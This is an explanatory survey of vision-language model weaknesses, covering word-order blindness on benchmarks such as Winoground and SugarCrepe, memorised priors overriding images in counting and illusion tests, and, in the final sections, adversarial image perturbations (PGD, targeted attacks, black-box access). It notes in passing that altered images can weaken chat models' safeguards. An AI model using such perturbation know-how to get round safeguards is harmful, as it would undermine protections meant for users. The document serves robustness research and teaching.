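Suppose that each of CLIP's 400 million captions had one reversed partner somewhere in the collection. The chance that both land in the same batch would be about 1 in 12,200. When they do, a model that ignores word order gives them the same similarity, so its probability for the right caption is at most one half and its loss at least log 2, or 0.69. Averaged over all images, ignoring word order would add about

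$$\frac{0.69}{12{,}200}\approx 0.00006$$

to the loss, compared with 10.4 for pure guessing. Few real captions have a reversed partner at all, so the true cost is smaller still.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, argue that contrastive training rewards treating a caption as a "bag of words", an unordered collection. They shuffled the words of the captions in two standard image-search tests, and most models found the right picture almost as often as before. Cutting the images into nine pieces and rearranging them also made little difference to most models. Ordinary search tests therefore can't reveal the weakness. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure: CLIP encodes "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass" almost identically, and the problem persists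 in larger CLIP and SigLIP models.

### Winoground

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, tested models on 400 examples, each with two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. Let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between image *i* and caption *j*, with caption 1 belonging to image 1 and caption 2 to image 2. An example counts as correct under each score if these conditions hold:

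| Score | What the model must do | Condition | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Pick the right caption for both images | $s_{11}>s_{12}$ and $s_{22}>s_{21}$ | 25% |
| Image | Pick the right image for both captions | $s_{11}>s_{21}$ and $s_{22}>s_{12}$ | 25% |
| Group | Do both | All four | 16.7% |

The group score requires $s_{11}$ and $s_{22}$ to be the two highest of the four similarities. There are six ways to choose two similarities out of four, so random similarities pass one time in six.

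Crowd workers had a text score of 89.5%, an image score of 88.5% and a group score of 85.5%. CLIP's ViT-B/32 had 30.75%, 10.5% and 8%. All the models in this test had group scores below chance, but this doesn't mean that they systematically confused who was doing what. These invented similarities show another way to fail:

| | "a dog chasing a cat" | "a cat chasing a dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Image of the dog chasing the cat | 0.30 | 0.29 |
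| Image of the cat chasing the dog | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Each image is closer to its own caption than to the other, so the model passes the text score. But the first image is closer than the second to both captions, perhaps because its animals are larger, so the model picks it for both captions and fails the image and group scores.

*Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) proposes comparing the two complete pairings instead. The model passes if $s_{11}+s_{22}>s_{12}+s_{21}$, which holds in the example (0.55 against 0.53). This rule raises a small SigLIP model's score on Winoground from 10.25% to 67%. Random similarities would pass half the time, so 67% shows some sensitivity to word order, but not much. The rule also relies on knowing that each caption fits exactly one of the two images, information that a search engine lacks about the pictures in its collection.

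Winoground tests more than word order. One caption, for a picture of a zebra, is "it starts with Z and ends with A". *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual text. The test also has only 400 examples, too few for reliable scores on particular relations.

### Wrong captions that read badly

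Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a much larger test, Attribution, Relation, and Order (ARO), with more than 50,000 cases. In the relation and attribute parts, the model chooses between a correct caption and one with words swapped, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP scored 63% on relations and 62% on attributes, where guessing would score 50%. BLIP, another image-text model, reached 88% on attributes, but for one photograph it chose "the grass is eating the horse" with a probability of 81%. The order part offers the original caption and four scrambled versions, so guessing would score 20%. CLIP scored 46% on one collection of captions and 59% on another.

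A photograph is unlikely to show grass eating a horse, so a model can reject that caption without seeing the image. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the captions from ARO and similar tests to two text-only models, one that rates plausibility and one that checks grammar. Choosing the more plausible or more grammatical caption beat all 17 CLIP models on nine of ten tasks. A high score on these tests is therefore poor evidence of compositional understanding. CLIP's low scores are still informative, because it did badly even though the wording often revealed the correct caption.

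Hsieh and colleagues built their own test, SugarCrepe, by having ChatGPT write fluent, plausible wrong captions and checking by hand that they didn't fit the image. They then selected items so that the wrong caption seemed more plausible or grammatical as often as the right one did. This reduced the text-only models' accuracy to about 50%, the chance level. The table compares two CLIP models trained on the same 2 billion image-text pairs.

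| Change that makes the caption wrong | 212 million parameters | 2.5 billion parameters | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an object | 92.9 | 96.7 | 100 |
| Replace an attribute | 84.9 | 88.1 | 99 |
| Replace a relation | 72.4 | 74.8 | 97 |
| Swap two attributes | 71.0 | 74.9 | 100 |
| Swap two objects | 63.0 | 62.2 | 99 |

Replacing an object in the caption introduces a word that matches nothing in the picture, so a model can notice the error without using word order. When two objects in the caption are swapped, all the words still match the picture. The model with 12 times as many parameters does no better on these swaps, though with only 246 items, each score has a 95% interval of about ±6 points.

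### Training on hard negatives

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further on COCO photographs using hard negatives, which are wrong captions that differ only slightly from the right ones. For each image, they added a caption with swapped words to the batch, along with some similar images. A model that ignores word order then has a loss of about 0.69 per image instead of almost zero. The resulting model, NegCLIP, raised accuracy from 63% to 81% on ARO's relation test, from 62% to 71% on its attribute test, and from 46% to 86% on one of the order tests.

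Much of this improvement did not transfer to better-written tests, apparently because the models had learned to spot awkward captions. Hsieh and colleagues compared training on swapped captions with ordinary further training on the same photographs. The swapped captions raised accuracy from 68.8% to 94.5% on swaps written in the old style, but only from 70.8% to 76.2% on SugarCrepe's swaps.

A model can also learn that any small change to a caption makes it wrong. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, tested this with hard positives, small changes that keep the meaning. If the original caption is "cutting board next to pan", "cutting board near pan" should still match the image and "cutting board far from pan" should not. The table gives results for captions with a replaced word. A model is oversensitive on an item if it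 ranks the wrong caption between the two correct ones.

| Model | Original beats wrong caption | Both correct captions beat wrong caption | Oversensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 |
| DAC-LLM (hard negatives and several generated captions per image) | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 |
| Hard negatives only | 73.9 | 55.7 | 21.0 |
| Hard negatives and hard positives | 69.0 | 58.0 | 16.9 |
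| Chance | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Humans | 97 | 97 | 0 |

Some drop between the first two columns is inevitable, since adding a second condition to the test lowers even random scores by 16.7 points. CLIP's drop of 14.9 points is therefore not a sign of oversensitivity, but DAC-LLM's drop of 38.7 points is far too large for the added condition alone to explain. DAC-LLM beats CLIP by 26 points on the usual test, but by only 2 when the paraphrase must also match.

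DAC-LLM also gives correct captions lower similarity scores than CLIP does, averaging 0.160 compared with 0.234. Developers who filter image-text pairs with a fixed similarity threshold would reject many good pairs if they switched from CLIP to DAC-LLM without lowering the threshold.

DAC-LLM was still oversensitive after training on richer captions, which could teach a model relations by describing them. Kamath and colleagues suggest that the generated captions differ too much from the original to teach the effect of a small change. They also claim that adding paraphrases to another model's training made it more oversensitive, but their figures are mixed. That model's oversensitivity rose from 20.8% to 22.8% on swaps and fell from 39.9% to 29.8% on replacements. None of these models was trained from scratch on detailed captions, so the results provide little evidence about that approach.

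Adding hard positives to hard negatives improved accuracy by only 2.3 points on replacements and 0.6 on swaps. The benefit also depended on the kind of change used in training. A model trained only on swaps got 51.6% on replacements, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on both. Developers of newer methods have started to check for this problem. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) includes the hard positives in its evaluation, alongside ARO, SugarCrepe and a test of spatial relations.

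### Paired images and questions

*NaturalBench* (2024) tests multimodal language models by asking the same two questions about each of two similar images. As in VQA v2, each question, such as "Are the two people looking in the same direction?", has a different answer for each image. Group accuracy counts an example as correct only if all four answers are right. Random guessing between two options per question would achieve this one time in 16.

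The researchers searched for pairs of captioned photographs that CLIP and BLIP-2 matched wrongly, had ChatGPT write the questions, and kept those on which two human annotators agreed. When they trained GPT-3.5 on half of the questions and answers without the images, it did no better than chance on the other half, though it had done well on six earlier benchmarks when trained the same way.

People scored above 90%, while GPT-4o scored more than 50 points lower. The models often gave the same answer for both images. However, group accuracy is a harsh measure, like MMBench's rotation rule. If errors were independent, a model with 80% accuracy on single questions would have a group accuracy of only 41%. The selection also favours images that are hard for CLIP, which puts models with a CLIP encoder at a disadvantage.

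### How much of the failure comes from the encoder

If an encoder gives two different images nearly the same vector, the language model may have no way to tell them apart. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) introduced MMVP, a test built from 150 such pairs. The two images in each pair have CLIP vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.95 but DINOv2 vectors with a similarity below 0.6. The questions are about differences between the images, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing would score 25%. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini beat guessing, and GPT-4V was more than 50 percentage points behind people.

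A companion test, MMVP-VLM, has CLIP-type models match images to short descriptions, with 15 pairs for each of nine visual patterns. The best of ten models matched 10 of the 15 pairs on colour, but none matched more than 5 on position and relations. Multimodal language models built on CLIP tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. With only nine patterns, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. The models may also share these failures because some patterns are harder for any model.

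Changing the encoder gives more direct evidence. The researchers mixed DINOv2's vectors with CLIP's in LLaVA. Accuracy on MMVP rose as DINOv2's share increased to 75%, so part of the failure came from CLIP. But LLaVA became worse at following instructions, probably because DINOv2's training involves no text. Feeding in both sets of vectors side by side, instead of adding them together, improved MMVP accuracy without this loss. However, the test favours DINOv2, because the researchers chose pairs that DINOv2 separates. Pairs that DINOv2 encodes alike and CLIP doesn't could give the opposite result.

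Similar CLIP vectors also don't prove that the encoder has lost the detail. A cosine of 0.95 still leaves an angle of 18 degrees between the vectors. LLaVA's language model receives a vector for each patch, and these may preserve details missing from the single whole-image vector. On MMVP-VLM, the small SigLIP model tested by Zhu and colleagues scores 23.0% under the strict group rule and 81.5% when it only has to score the right pairing higher than the wrong one, for which chance is 50%. Its vectors therefore contain more of the relevant information than the strict score suggests. To find which part of a system fails on the dog's direction, testers could train a simple classifier on the patch vectors. If the classifier can tell left from right and the full system can't, the fault lies in the projector or the language model.

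### What newer models have repaired

Multimodal language models now do far better on Winoground than CLIP-type models. Testers can get a similarity score from such a model by asking whether the image shows what the caption describes and using the probability of "yes". Bhattacharya (2026) tested the open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking in *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding*, and Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1.

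| Model | Winoground group score |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 8.0 |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.3 |
| Chance | 16.7 |
| GPT-4V with specially designed prompts | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 62.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.8 |
| Crowd workers | 85.5 |

Knowledge of language alone can't explain these scores, because a model that ignored the images would give both the same similarity and fail every example. Bhattacharya raised Qwen's score to 66.0%, a gain of about 13 examples out of 400, by having it use a scene graph, which is a list of who does what to whom extracted from the caption. Scene graphs barely helped weaker models or lowered their scores.

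Under the strict pairing rule, GPT-4.1 scores almost 16 points below the crowd workers' 85.5%. Zhu and colleagues report 91.4% for GPT-4.1 and call it the first result above human performance, but they compare a score under their more lenient rule with a human score under the strict one. The crowd workers also judged each image and caption separately, without knowing that every caption had exactly one match.

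Matching colours to objects is nearly solved for GPT-4.1, which has a group score of 91.1% on ColorSwap, a test that swaps the colours of objects in captions. SigLIP-B16 scores only 30.3%, so an image search built on a similar encoder can confuse a black dog and white cat with a white dog and black cat, even if a chat assistant can tell them apart. Models have also improved at recognising spatial position, judging by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score of 77.2% on the filtered spatial questions in the MMGist audit.

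*Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) tested whether OpenAI models could judge what a figure in a picture could see and what was on its left or right. The GPT models' accuracy mostly fell as the figure's viewpoint turned away from the camera's. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, succeeded when the figure had the same view as the camera or the opposite one, but failed at angles in between. An opposite view only requires swapping left and right, so a model can get it right without working out the scene from the figure's position. When a task combined hidden objects with left and right, every model's accuracy fell to chance or close to zero. The models included GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, which are no longer current, so newer ones may do better.

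## Expectations that override the picture

Most multimodal language models answer "four" when asked how many legs the dog in a photograph has, even if the photograph has been edited so that the dog plainly has five. Nearly every dog in their training data has four legs, in text as well as in pictures.

The edited photograph is a counterfactual image, a picture of something familiar with one feature changed so that the usual answer is wrong, as with the green apple.

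### Counting legs, stripes and stars

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 1,392 images on seven subjects. For the animals, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini list 100 well-known species and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash draw each one from the side, then add a leg. They kept 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five, and saved each picture at three sizes. They also used image generators to alter logos on shoes and cars, for example by giving an Adidas logo four stripes instead of three.

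Code generated the other images. It added or removed a star or stripe on national flags, removed or replaced one piece in the starting position of a board game, and added or removed a row or column on game boards. It also drew optical illusions, both in their classic form and with the right answer reversed. Finally, it drew grids of dots or tally marks in which one cell breaks the pattern.

The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini with neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" All five models answered every question correctly on 66 unedited pictures. On the test images, the models' average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched a wrong answer the researchers had predicted, usually the memorised number. The last column shows GPT-5, which the researchers tested separately.

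| Subject | Images | Five models, correct (%) | Five models, predicted wrong answer (%) | GPT-5, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 273 | 2.1 | 94.1 | 4.8 |
| Logos | 207 | 6.1 | 93.0 | 15.0 |
| Flags | 120 | 9.3 | 88.9 | 25.8 |
| Chess pieces | 144 | 26.3 | 67.9 | 84.7 |
| Game boards | 84 | 2.3 | 93.5 | 18.2 |
| Optical illusions | 396 | 50.9 | 49.1 | 48.5 |
| Patterned grids | 168 | 22.4 | 43.5 | 18.2 |

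The 75.70% is an average over subjects that measure different things. The illusion questions are yes-no, so practically every wrong answer counts as the predicted one. In the grids, the predicted answer comes from the neighbouring cells, since the models could not have memorised a new pattern. For the five subjects with a well-known number, the models were right 9.2% of the time and gave the usual number 87.5% of the time.

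The perfect score on unedited pictures shows that the models recognise the subjects, but not that they can count. A model that can't count the 19 lines of a Go board would still be right about a normal board by recalling the number. Legs are a fairer test because animals have so few. People who saw an edited animal for two seconds gave the right number of legs 93.75% of the time.

Telling the models to answer only from what is visible raised their average accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7. Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini a stronger hint by showing it a four-legged and a five-legged example and telling it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers with the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. Most answers were now other wrong numbers, so suppressing the expected answer rarely led to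 a correct count. GPT-4.1 reached 60.8% with the same help, but it could often have guessed "five" from the five-legged example.

### A linear probe for the leg count

To find where the extra leg gets lost, Vo and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers like those used to study mirages, on the vectors inside a model. If *h* is the vector at some stage, the probe calculates

$$P(\text{five legs})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

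and training adjusts only the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Such a classifier can do very little computation of its own. If it succeeds on new pictures, *h* must already contain information that separates the two classes.

The researchers probed LLaVA-OneVision-S, an open model that combines a SigLIP vision encoder with a language model of 0.5 billion parameters. They generated 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs, trained the probes on 5,598 of them and tested on 696. At each stage of the model, they averaged its vectors into one vector per picture. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with plain pictures of four or five rectangles.

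| Stage | Animals (%) | Rectangles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder's output | 95.3 | 99.4 |
| Probe after the projector | 91.2 | 98.4 |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.1 | 100.0 |
| The full model's own answers | 49.7 | 65.5 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The full model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals, although a probe could tell them from four-legged ones at every stage. The probe's accuracy fell by only about 2 points inside the language model, and the large drop came between the last layer and the answer. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg but the language model overrides this information with memorised knowledge.

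The results point to the language side, but memorised knowledge may explain only part of the failure. Rectangles have no usual number to recall, yet the model's answers about them were 34.5 points less accurate than the last probe, compared with 39.4 points for the animals. This small language model seems to be poor at turning visible quantities into numbers, whatever the subject.

The probe may also have had an easier task than counting. The five-legged animals went through an extra editing step, and the experiments on dataset bias showed that classifiers are good at detecting traces of image processing. Some of the 95.3% could come from such traces. The probe also reads an average over many positions, so its result doesn't show that the information reached the position from which the model produces its answer.

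The experiment shows that one model with about 0.9 billion parameters can fail on a question even when its vision encoder supplies useful evidence. It can't establish that GPT-5 or Gemini fails for the same reason.

### CounterCount

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a wider range of subjects, with edits such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. A Google image generator produced the benchmark's 554 pairs of pictures, and people checked them. The pictures in each pair are meant to differ only in the number of one part. For each picture, 16 models chose from four possible numbers.

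The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the edited ones. They chose the usual number for 39.1% of the edited pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%. The usual number therefore accounted for 77% of the errors, compared with about a third if the errors had been spread randomly over the three wrong options.

People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the edited ones. These scores are based on majority votes among 25 people per picture, so individuals were probably less accurate. Still, the small difference suggests that the edits were easy to see.

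Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the edited ones. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, scored 64.6% on the edited pictures. The models wrongly gave the usual number more often when parts were removed (64 to 67% of pictures) than when parts were added (22 to 36%).

Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question barely changed the results, so recognising the parrot in the picture is enough for the models to recall the usual number, even without its name in the prompt. When Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy rose by 4.3 points.

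They also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the computation. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the relevant image regions received 35% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. Artificially increasing this attention raised the average accuracy of 14 open models by 3.3 points. This supports the idea that models underuse visual evidence, including models larger than the one tested with the linear probe. But the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model, which inflates the gain, and even so, it leaves most of the errors unexplained.

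### Illusions with the answer reversed

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. Many models correctly call them equal, but the picture is famous and a model could have learned the answer from texts about it, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model measures size better than people do.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested this with 27 classic illusions. They changed each picture so that the usual answer became wrong, for example by making the two central circles actually different in size. They also made matched controls without the part that causes the illusion, such as the surrounding circles. A model had to answer both "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?" correctly to get credit.

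| Model | Illusion, original (%) | Illusion, reversed (%) | Control, original (%) | Control, reversed (%) | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.7 | 23.1 | 89.0 | 30.3 | 0.81 |

*R* compares the change in accuracy on the illusions with the change on the controls:

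$$R=\frac{|A_{\text{illusion, original}}-A_{\text{illusion, reversed}}|}{|A_{\text{control, original}}-A_{\text{control, reversed}}|}$$

For GPT-5 this ratio is 87.3/44.3, or 1.97, so reversing the answer lowered accuracy about twice as much when the familiar illusion was present. The average over original and reversed illusions does not show this difference, because it is between 46% and 49% for all four models.

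The controls also show that memory can't explain all the errors. Even without the surrounding circles or similar cues, GPT-5 failed on almost half of the reversed pictures and Qwen3-VL-235B on 70%. These models either can't see the differences well or tend to answer "same" regardless. Sun and colleagues conclude that the causes differ between model families. Claude Opus 4.1's *R* of about 1 shows only that its accuracy fell about equally with and without the illusion, though they interpret it as competition between perception and memory.

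When GPT-5 was told to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully, its accuracy on reversed size illusions rose by 64.0 points, but its accuracy on the original illusions fell by 84.3 points. It now mostly failed to recognise equal sizes as equal. This looks more like switching from one standard answer to another than measuring better.

### POPE and the missing image tokens

An expectation can also lead a model to report an object that isn't there, an error called object hallucination. POPE, a widely used test for this error, consists of yes-no questions about whether a picture contains a particular object. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the picture a model needs to do well on POPE.

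Randomly deleting 75% of the image tokens, the vectors that pass from the vision encoder to the language model, lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about 3%. Two larger models did slightly better with 25% of the tokens deleted than with none deleted.

Random deletion rarely removes a large object completely. If an object covers 20 patches and each patch has a 75% chance of deletion, the chance of losing all 20 is

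$$0.75^{20}\approx 0.3\%$$

An object that covers two patches would disappear 56% of the time. The encoder also mixes information between patches before the deletion, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge, so the remaining tokens may contain traces of the deleted ones.

Blackening parts of the picture itself avoids this mixing, and it lowered scores more. With 75% of the area black, seven models' POPE scores fell from 94–98% to 76–81%. With no picture, they scored 50–57%, close to guessing. The paper's heading "Vision is not Needed" is therefore too strong. Models need the picture to do well on POPE, but a rough impression of it is often enough. A developer who deletes image tokens to save computing time could therefore see almost no loss on POPE even if the model has become worse at reading small print or counting thin legs.

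The surroundings of an object can also suggest the answer, as they did when Hosseini and colleagues deleted objects from photographs. Lan and colleagues used an image generator to replace an object with an unrelated one. Six models still reported the original object in 27 to 63% of cases. A second example of the object elsewhere in the picture could make some of these answers correct, but is unlikely to explain rates this high.

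Adding "unknown" as an answer option made little difference. Six of the seven models almost never chose it, even without a picture, which is consistent with other models inventing descriptions of missing images.

### When it makes sense to trust the expectation

Relying on expectations can be rational when images are noisy. A fifth leg in a blurred photograph is more likely to be a shadow, a tail or another animal's leg. Bayes' rule shows how strong the visual evidence has to be. If *r* is a reading of "five legs" from the picture, then

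$$\frac{P(5\mid r)}{P(4\mid r)}=\frac{P(5)}{P(4)}\times\frac{P(r\mid 5)}{P(r\mid 4)}$$

The first factor on the right is how common five-legged animals are compared with four-legged ones. The second is how much more often the reading "five" occurs with five legs than with four. Suppose the reading is correct 95% of the time for both kinds of animal, so the second factor is 0.95/0.05, or 19. The result depends on the setting:

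| Share of pictures with five legs | Accuracy of the reading | Probability of five legs after reading "five" | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.2% | Four |
| 1 in 20 | 95% | 50% | Either |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 95% | Five |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9999% | 99% | Five |

The linear probe achieved about 95% accuracy on the encoder's output. A model with no better evidence than that would make fewer mistakes on ordinary photographs by always answering "four". In a test where half the animals have five legs, that answer is wrong half the time. It is also wrong for rare cases in clear pictures, as the last row shows.

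A rational observer should rely less on expectation as the picture becomes clearer. The people in the leg-counting test did so, giving the usual number of legs for 34% of the edited animals after seeing them for 0.2 seconds but for only 5% after two seconds. Enlarging the test images from 384 to 1,152 pixels, however, raised the five models' average accuracy only from 15.4% to 18.3%.

A warning that pictures may be edited should also weaken the expectation of the usual count, because edited pictures are more likely to show an unusual one. When Alzahrani and colleagues gave such a warning, accuracy on the edited pictures rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Noise can't justify most of these errors, because people found the same pictures easy.

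The better answer also depends on how harmful each mistake is. In the first row of the table, four legs are still 526 times as likely as five. If missing a real fifth leg is more than 526 times as harmful as a false alarm, the model should flag the picture for checking.

### Newer models, longer reasoning and image tools

Progress on this problem has been uneven. GPT-5 averaged 30.7% on the test by Vo and colleagues, compared with 20.3% for o4-mini, the best of the original five models. Much of the gain came from counting chess pieces, where GPT-5 scored 84.7% and o4-mini 44.1%. On the other six subjects GPT-5 averaged 21.7% and o4-mini 16.3%, and on animals GPT-5 still got fewer than 5% right. Grok 4 scored 17.7% overall, below o4-mini.

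The higher scores on CounterCount don't prove that newer models have improved, because CounterCount offers answer options and includes larger changes, such as a giraffe with five heads. In most of the open model families tested on it, larger models did better on the edited pictures. The earlier test suggested the opposite, because Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the predicted wrong answer more often than the 7B version (68% compared with 53%).

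GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored below the best open models on CounterCount, but Alzahrani and colleagues ran them with reasoning turned off. Turning reasoning on for four open models raised their average accuracy on edited pictures by only 3.8 points, though the two closed models might gain more.

Longer reasoning also has mixed effects on real photographs. *Beyond What Meets the Eye* (Yang, Xiong et al., 2026) collects 904 photographs that mislead at first sight, such as one of a mug full of milk that seems to stand upside down. One task is to plan actions, such as putting a straw in the mug. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 43.9% to 57.0%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's fell from 63.6% to 57.9%. Gemini's drop amounts to only six of the 107 planning tasks and could be chance. Another Gemini model drafted the tasks and judged the answers, which may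 favour Gemini. Many of the photographs also mislead through perspective or unclear outlines, so errors on them may not be due to expectations.

Image tools let a model crop or enlarge part of a picture before it answers. With them, o4-mini's accuracy on the largest versions of the edited images rose only from 23.2% to 25.1%. The model used the tools for just 30% of the questions, and its accuracy on those questions averaged 51.6% across the subjects. Those questions may have been easier, because the model chose when to use the tools. On the animals, it got only 8.3% right even with the tools.

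Marking each leg before counting worked much better. Moondream-2B, a small open model trained to return the coordinates of every object it counts, got 74.4% of the edited animals right. Molmo-72B, which can also mark points, got 90.1% right when it did so. But Moondream scored 1.8% on the game boards and zero on the patterned grids, so pointing did not make it reliable at counting in general.

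## How small changes to an image change the output

An adversarial perturbation changes a model's answer while the picture still looks the same to a person. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of a crane lifting a large piece of concrete. After changes of at most 2 brightness levels out of 255, the open model LLaVA described the scene as a man in camouflage sitting on a lawn mower.

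### The attacker's problem

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large. If *f* is the model, *x* the image, *y* the right answer and δ the change to the image, the attacker looks for

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value in the image. The perturbation budget ε limits this change. With a budget of 4/255, a value of 100 can become anything from 96 to 104, and the attacker can change every value at once.

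The budget is a rough measure of whether two images look the same to a person. A picture shifted one pixel to the left looks the same, but its values along sharp edges change by far more than 4 levels. Some researchers instead limit the overall length of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). A length of 2, spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each value by only about 1.3 levels, but the attacker may concentrate the change on a few pixels, so results under the two kinds of budget are not comparable.

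An attacker can alter an image to cause any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). In a targeted attack, the attacker minimises the loss for the chosen answer. Altered images can also weaken a chat model's safeguards, which is a separate problem from errors of perception.

Attackers also differ in their access to the model. With full ("white-box") access, they know the parameters and can calculate the gradient, which shows how fast and in which direction the loss changes with each value in the image. With "black-box" access, they can only send images and observe the output. *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls full access a fundamental but idealised setting, since developers of commercial products seldom release the parameters. However, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of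 Multi-modal Large Language Models*, call one of their tests black-box although the attacker has the model's parameters and lacks only the random noise that the user adds to each image.

The standard attack with full access to the model is projected gradient descent (PGD). It moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings any value that has changed too much back within the allowed range, and repeats this with a new gradient, often 50 or 100 times.

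### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with the simplest kind of classifier. It multiplies each of the *n* values in the image by a weight, adds up the products, and chooses between two classes according to whether the total score is positive or negative. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. If *m* is the average size of the weights, ignoring their signs, the score rises by

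$$\varepsilon\, m\, n=\frac{4}{255}\times 0.001\times 150{,}528\approx 2.4$$

for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an average weight of 0.001 and a budget of 4/255. The same shift downwards would take an image with a score of 1.2, which corresponds to a probability of 77%, to a probability of 24%.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each value goes up or down by ε at random and all the weights have the same size, the typical shift in the score is

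$$\varepsilon\, m\,\sqrt{n}\approx 0.006$$

This is smaller by a factor of √150,528, or 388. A model can therefore handle camera noise well and still fail on a perturbation no larger than that noise. Training on noise doesn't help much. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on handwritten digits with random changes to every pixel, and the networks still misclassified 86% and 90% of adversarial digits.

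Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers keep deep networks close to linear because such networks are easier to train. As evidence, they showed that deep networks can be misled by an attack that is the best possible only if the model is linear. The attack changes the image in a single step of size ε, in the direction given by the signs of the gradient. It misled an ImageNet classifier when each pixel value changed by about one brightness level.

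The effect of a small change on a linear classifier depends on how the largest shift in score it can cause compares with the score of an ordinary image. The number of pixels alone doesn't determine this. Doubling an image's width and height gives four times as many values, but a linear classifier can assign the enlarged images the same scores as before with weights a quarter of the size, and the largest shift is still 2.4. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a similar condition: a small change is enough if the score is small compared with the length of the weight vector. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that some linear classifiers don't have this problem.

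Many deep networks compute a different linear function in each of a large number of small regions. The linear explanation assumes that an image and its altered version lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption directly and concluded that it is false. The two images lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed significantly more regions than a path in a random direction. However, the linear functions in neighbouring regions may differ only slightly, so the number of crossings doesn't show how wrong the linear estimate is.

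### Real but fragile features

The arithmetic explains how small changes can add up, but not why training produces weights that respond to patterns people can't see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to "non-robust features" in the data, which are patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. Training a network only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using them.

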